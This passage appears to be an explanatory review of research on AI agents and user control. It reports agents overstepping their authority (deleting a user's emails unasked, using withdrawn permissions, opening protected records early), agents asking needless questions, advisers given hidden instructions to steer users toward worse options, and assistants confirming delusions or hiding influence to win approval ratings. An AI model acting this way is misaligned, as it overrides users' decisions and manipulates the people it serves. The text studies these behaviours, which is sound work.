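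*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum to fix an error but may not post there from the user's account. The test environment did not block the unauthorised actions, but every task could be completed without them.

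Four language models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
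| Unauthorised action causes direct harm | 17.9% |
| Unauthorised action causes no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures only | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |

More reasoning made no overall difference to how often agents overstepped their authority. Success at the task made no difference either, with agents overstepping in 19.1% of completed runs. Ordinary pressures led to significantly more overstepping than planted instructions did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority.

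Every task grew out of a case where an agent had already overstepped, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in daily use. It could also be too low for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance. Consulting the user correlated with a lower rate, even after adjusting for model, framework, effort and type of task, but agents may ask more often in situations where they would have behaved well anyway.

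Zhang and colleagues open with an invented user, Emily, whose agent is supposed to suggest emails to delete but deletes some promotional ones on its own. She loses nothing important, and the agent has probably judged her wishes correctly, but it has made a decision she had kept for herself. A better user model wouldn't prevent this, and could make it more common. If the agent estimates a 0.97 probability that Emily wants a message deleted, the calculation at the start of this section favours deleting it.

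A designer could subtract a penalty for unauthorised actions. When a question costs 0.2, any penalty above 0.2 makes asking better than acting, even if the agent is certain what the user wants. But a penalty can be outweighed. Suppose it is 0.5, and Emily is in a meeting, so that a question costs 1.5. The agent would then act without authority whenever its probability exceeded 0.875. It is safer to treat authority as a limit on the choices:

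$$\max_{a\,\in\,\mathcal A_{\text{allowed}}}\;\sum_g b(g)\,U(a,g)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the agent's belief that the user has goal $g$, and $U(a,g)$ is the value of action $a$ for that goal. The user model helps choose among the allowed actions but can't add to them. Ferreira similarly distinguishes what an agent infers about its user from its *mandate*, a standing authorisation that the user can revoke. In Horvitz's calculation, a "yes" from the user is only evidence of what the user wants, but here it also gives permission.

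### Confirmation steps and hard permissions

A limit written only in an agent's instructions depends on the agent to remember it and check it in time. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents in a simulated company find out what they are allowed to do before they act. In over 99% of 6,246 runs, the agent looked something up before acting, but often it looked up the wrong thing. Two of the systems opened protected records before or at the same time as the relevant policy in about 46% of runs. When the strongest systems gathered enough evidence first, they decided correctly in at least 97% of cases where the action was forbidden, so their main problem was acting too early.

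Developers can enforce the limit from outside the language model in two ways. With a confirmation step, the software pauses before certain actions until the user approves. With a hard permission, the account blocks any action the user hasn't allowed. If Yue had given her agent permission to read messages but not to delete them, it could not have deleted any, even if it had lost her rule.

Confirmation is more flexible because the user can judge each case, but it works only if they do so. With the original values and a probability of 0.5 that the user wants the action, asking a careful user is worth 0.3. If the user approves 80% of unwanted actions out of habit, asking is worth −0.9, and the assistant would do better to wait. The simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' study always answered and always refused unauthorised actions, so the study couldn't show this effect.

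People also complain about agents asking needless questions, though apparently less than about agents acting without asking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, counts 81 cases of agents asking when they should have gone ahead, 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 498 of agents going beyond the intended task. Users may be less inclined to report a minor interruption than a deleted file, so the true gap could be smaller.

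Hard permissions don't depend on anyone's attention, but they are coarse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. Spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things each included both kinds of action. A permission covering all spending would either block a purchase the user needed or allow one they never asked for. Only access to private data could be blocked outright without stopping an action the user needed. For the other categories, a user could combine hard permissions with confirmation, for example by setting a fixed spending limit and requiring confirmation for any purchase below it.

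An agent's authority also changes over time, and its memory can then work against the user. *CoSec* (2026) classifies 795 security failures that followed a change in what an agent was allowed to do. In 30% of them, the agent carried on with an earlier job or relied on earlier memory, and in another 19% it kept using a withdrawn permission. An account that checks permissions at the time of each action would refuse actions that were no longer allowed, whatever the agent remembered, but it couldn't make the agent forget information it had already read.

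## Measuring whether users are in control

Permissions and confirmation steps limit what an agent may do, but they don't show how much of the result the user decided. A user can approve every step of a plan that the agent chose. Researchers can measure control in several ways, but each can miss something important.

### What each instrument can detect

| Instrument | What researchers record | What it can miss |
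|---|---|---|
| Agency questionnaire | Agreement with statements about feeling in control | Influence the user didn't notice |
| Intentional binding | How close together an action and its effect seem | Whether the user chose the effect |
| Opposing force | Force or work against the user's movement | Users who give in without pushing back |
| Override count | How often users reverse what the assistant does | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
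| Randomised leaning | Whether outcomes change when the assistant favours another option | Whether users welcomed the influence |

Answers to a questionnaire depend on its wording. In Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, for example, players answered differently when asked about their "actions" than when asked about their "intended actions".

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of felt agency. In a typical experiment, people press a key, hear a tone 250 milliseconds later, and use a fast-moving clock hand to judge when each happened. After a voluntary press, the two events seem closer together than they were. If someone places them 190 milliseconds apart, the binding is 60 milliseconds. The effect is usually weaker when something else moves the finger, which is why psychologists use it to measure agency. It suits key presses better than continuous steering, and researchers disagree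 about whether it measures agency or only the belief that one event caused the other. A user could also show strong binding after pressing a button whose effect the assistant had chosen.

Opposing force is a suitable measure for physical guidance, and recording it doesn't interrupt the user. But as the Soft-Nash experiment showed, it doesn't distinguish between correcting a user's slip and overruling their decision, and it falls to zero if the user stops resisting.

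Override counts are an ambiguous measure of user control. Suppose users override each of two assistants in 5% of cases. The first assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and its users catch every mistake. The second is wrong 40% of the time, and its users catch one mistake in eight. Researchers can tell the two apart by planting mistakes and counting how many the users catch.

To measure the assistant's influence on outcomes, researchers can randomly choose which option it favours. If an option is chosen more often when the assistant favours it, the assistant helped decide the outcomes, whatever users report. This method works best for decisions with more than one reasonable answer. It measures average influence over many decisions, so it can't establish whether a particular user made a particular choice independently.

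### Help that leaves room for natural variation

Studies of physical assistance have mostly measured how much control users feel they have. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, Panchea and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less agency when assistance suppresses the natural variation in how they move. Someone pushing a wheelchair from one doorway to another steers consistently near the doorways, where precision matters, and varies their path more in between. Most controllers treat this variation as error.

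Participants pushed a powered wheelchair from behind, using handles with force sensors. The researchers worked out each person's average path from 15 unassisted repetitions. The assistant then added a turning command to the user's own:

$$u=\lambda\,\gamma\,e_\theta$$

Here $e_\theta$ is the angle between the wheelchair's heading and a point slightly further along that person's average path, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the help. With constant help, $\lambda$ was 1 throughout. With selective help, it was 1 at both ends and fell to 0 halfway. The user alone controlled the speed. The user model is therefore explicit, combining a personal path with a shared pattern of variation. The table gives averages for the 18 people analysed.

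| Measure | No help | Constant help | Selective help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest variation in path (m²) | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Deviation from the average path near the goal (cm) | 1.84 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Sense of agency (1–7) | 5.69 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| Perceived usefulness (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.08 | 5.33 |
| User experience (−3 to 3) | 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

Participants' sense of agency was significantly lower with constant help than with selective help or no help. Some participants said that constant help made the wheelchair move as if it were on rails. Sense of agency did not differ significantly between selective help and no help, and precision near the goal was similar in all three conditions.

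The two kinds of help scored about the same on the general user-experience questionnaire, and both scored significantly higher than no help. A designer who used only that questionnaire would therefore have had no reason to choose selective help.

However, participants also got less help overall when it was selective, and no condition spread that smaller amount evenly along the path. The study therefore can't separate the effect of allowing natural variation from the effect of assisting less. Everyone also did the unassisted runs first, which makes comparisons with that condition less reliable.

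### Feeling in control while the robot moves the arm

The timing of help can also change how it feels, as it did in the muscle-stimulation studies. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built an assistant designed to time its help by recognising when the user is struggling.

The system estimates the user's emotional state from video of their face, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability of frustration, tiredness, stress or sadness stays above a threshold for one second, the robot takes control of one of its two arms and moves it towards an object. The user's commands to that arm have no effect until the movement ends.

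Thirty people used the robot to handle blocks and test tubes. Ten had no help, ten had help triggered by fixed geometric rules, and ten had the adaptive version.

| Measure | No help | Fixed rules | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt overall control (0–10) | 5.80 | 6.50 | 7.40 |
| Felt mastery of the task (0–10) | 6.10 | 7.10 | 8.40 |
| Share of the hardest task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

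Liang and colleagues conclude that adaptive help did not undermine users' sense of agency. Users were slightly less satisfied overall than with fixed rules, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the assistant being somewhat unpredictable while people were still getting used to it.

The people without help gave the lowest of these ratings, even though they never lost control of an arm. If the ratings measured actual control, theirs should have been the highest. Participants may have been rating how well they were coping, but that also fits poorly, because the adaptive group reported the most mastery and completed the least of the hardest task.

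The differences could also be due to chance, because each group had only ten people and the researchers did not test the ratings for significance. It is also unclear whether the assistant acted at the right moments, because its estimates of participants' emotional states matched their own descriptions only 26% of the time.

### A coin toss inside an expert's analysis

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, tested this assumption in a randomised trial. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to work out whether one thing causes another. Each used the agent Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the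 farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end the service.

The task in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) required four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. A competent analyst could defend any of the options the paper lists.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
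| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the participant's agent would favour, and participants weren't told this. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its view if the evidence was clearly against it.

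Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. This is what would happen if the coin settled 72% of the decisions and participants made the other 28% without regard to it, because half of that 28% would match the coin anyway. The researchers had registered four questions, with these results:

| What the agent's leaning might change | Effect (percentage points) | p-value |
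|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect. But in an exploratory analysis, its leanings on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore draw a conclusion independently and still reach the one the agent's earlier choices favoured.

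KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that participants switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The main limitation is that the agent had instructions to favour one side. The researchers also used a single task with made-up data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

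An agent without such instructions may argue less firmly, but it still tends to choose some options over others. In a separate check, one such agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, their conclusions could agree because the agent made similar choices for all of them.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the analyses, although participants decided less of what went into them. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

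### Why a questionnaire would have missed it

After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who always followed the agent's leaning were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

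Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. Someone who had agreed to measure crop yield per hectare could truthfully say that they had chosen it, but they couldn't observe what they would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. The researchers could estimate this only by comparing people whose agents leaned in different directions.

An override count would also have missed much of the influence, because many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to override when it gave its view. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

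The feeling of ownership may have been real, since a person can accept a good argument and hold the resulting view as their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so any participants it did persuade had usually heard only one side.

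People can misreport what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

### When the influence leaves users worse off

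Randomised leaning can't by itself show whether influence harms anyone, but researchers can adapt it by making one option clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated their options in financial or emotional decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

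Those advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 98% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with only the hidden instruction and 79% for the one that also used known persuasion techniques. The drop in ratings was far too small to show that most of these advisers' users had received advice designed to work against them.

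Satisfaction ratings can also fail to show that someone got a worse deal in a negotiation. In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, agents bought and sold goods for people without consulting them once trading began. Agents using a weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices than those using Opus, but the people they represented had little to compare their deals with. The Decoder reports that these people rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people whose agents used Opus.

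### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Experiments with assigned tasks can't show how often people hand over decisions in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

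Someone with many options is empowered in the information-theoretic sense, but can still be disempowered if they choose among those options because of a false belief. Deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, since people often have good reasons to defer, as they do with a doctor.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, the features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

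| Type | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Even at the low overall rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

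These figures are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and one level can be the difference between a moderate case and a severe one.

Direct evidence of harm was rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

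Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and then accepted the answer. A count of how often users overrode the system would therefore be low in the conversations where they gave up the most control.

The researchers also analysed a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. Anthropic reports that approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

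People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and some may like having someone else decide. The pattern is still a problem for developers who train assistants on immediate approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which predicts the reply people would prefer and supplies the reward during training. Although built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes preferred replies with more disempowerment potential.

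### What users can still do and judge for themselves

None of these ratings would reveal a change in the user's own abilities. In randomised trials from 2026 with 1,222 people, brief help from an AI made participants perform worse when they later worked without it. A questionnaire at the end of the assisted session would come too early to detect this.

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters more if the person needs the skill to check what the assistant has done.

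*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to it finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted an unfinished test so they could break the work into parts and examine the agent's output. The study is too small to establish that delegation caused the errors, but it shows why completion rate is a poor measure of control.

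Expertise isn't always enough, either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

### Combining the measures

A team testing a trip-planning assistant could record what users care about, such as a quiet hotel or a short journey, before they see any suggestions. It could then toss a coin to decide which of two equally suitable hotels the assistant favours. If users book whichever hotel it favours, the assistant is making the choice. That may be harmless if users don't mind which hotel they get, so the team also needs to check whether the bookings match the preferences it recorded.

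A good test of control is whether users follow good suggestions more often than bad ones. This is better than aiming for low influence, because a well-informed assistant should sometimes change people's minds. Users who accept 90% of suitable hotels and 20% of unsuitable ones are judging the advice, while users who accept 85% of both are probably deferring to the assistant. The team can test this by deliberately including some unsuitable suggestions, provided that it corrects them before anyone pays.

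The team would still need a questionnaire, because an assistant can do what users want and still make them feel pushed around. For a wheelchair or a robot arm, the team could also measure opposing force on tasks where users sometimes have a reason to leave the expected path. A second questionnaire after the trip would show whether users still endorsed their choices, and asking them to plan another trip alone would show what they could still do without help.

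Now suppose the team compares two versions of the assistant. With the first, users rate their control at 6.2 out of 7, but only 60% of bookings match their recorded preferences. With the second, they rate it at 5.4, and 90% match. A team that optimised felt control would release the first version, even though the second gives users more control over the outcome.

Felt control can also mislead in the other direction. In the Soft-Nash experiment, users felt most in control when they had no assistance. A learning system rewarded for high ratings of control could raise them by withdrawing useful help or by making its influence harder to notice. It might also change what users want. A match between preferences and outcomes would then be weak evidence of control, unless the team had recorded those preferences before the assistant could affect them.
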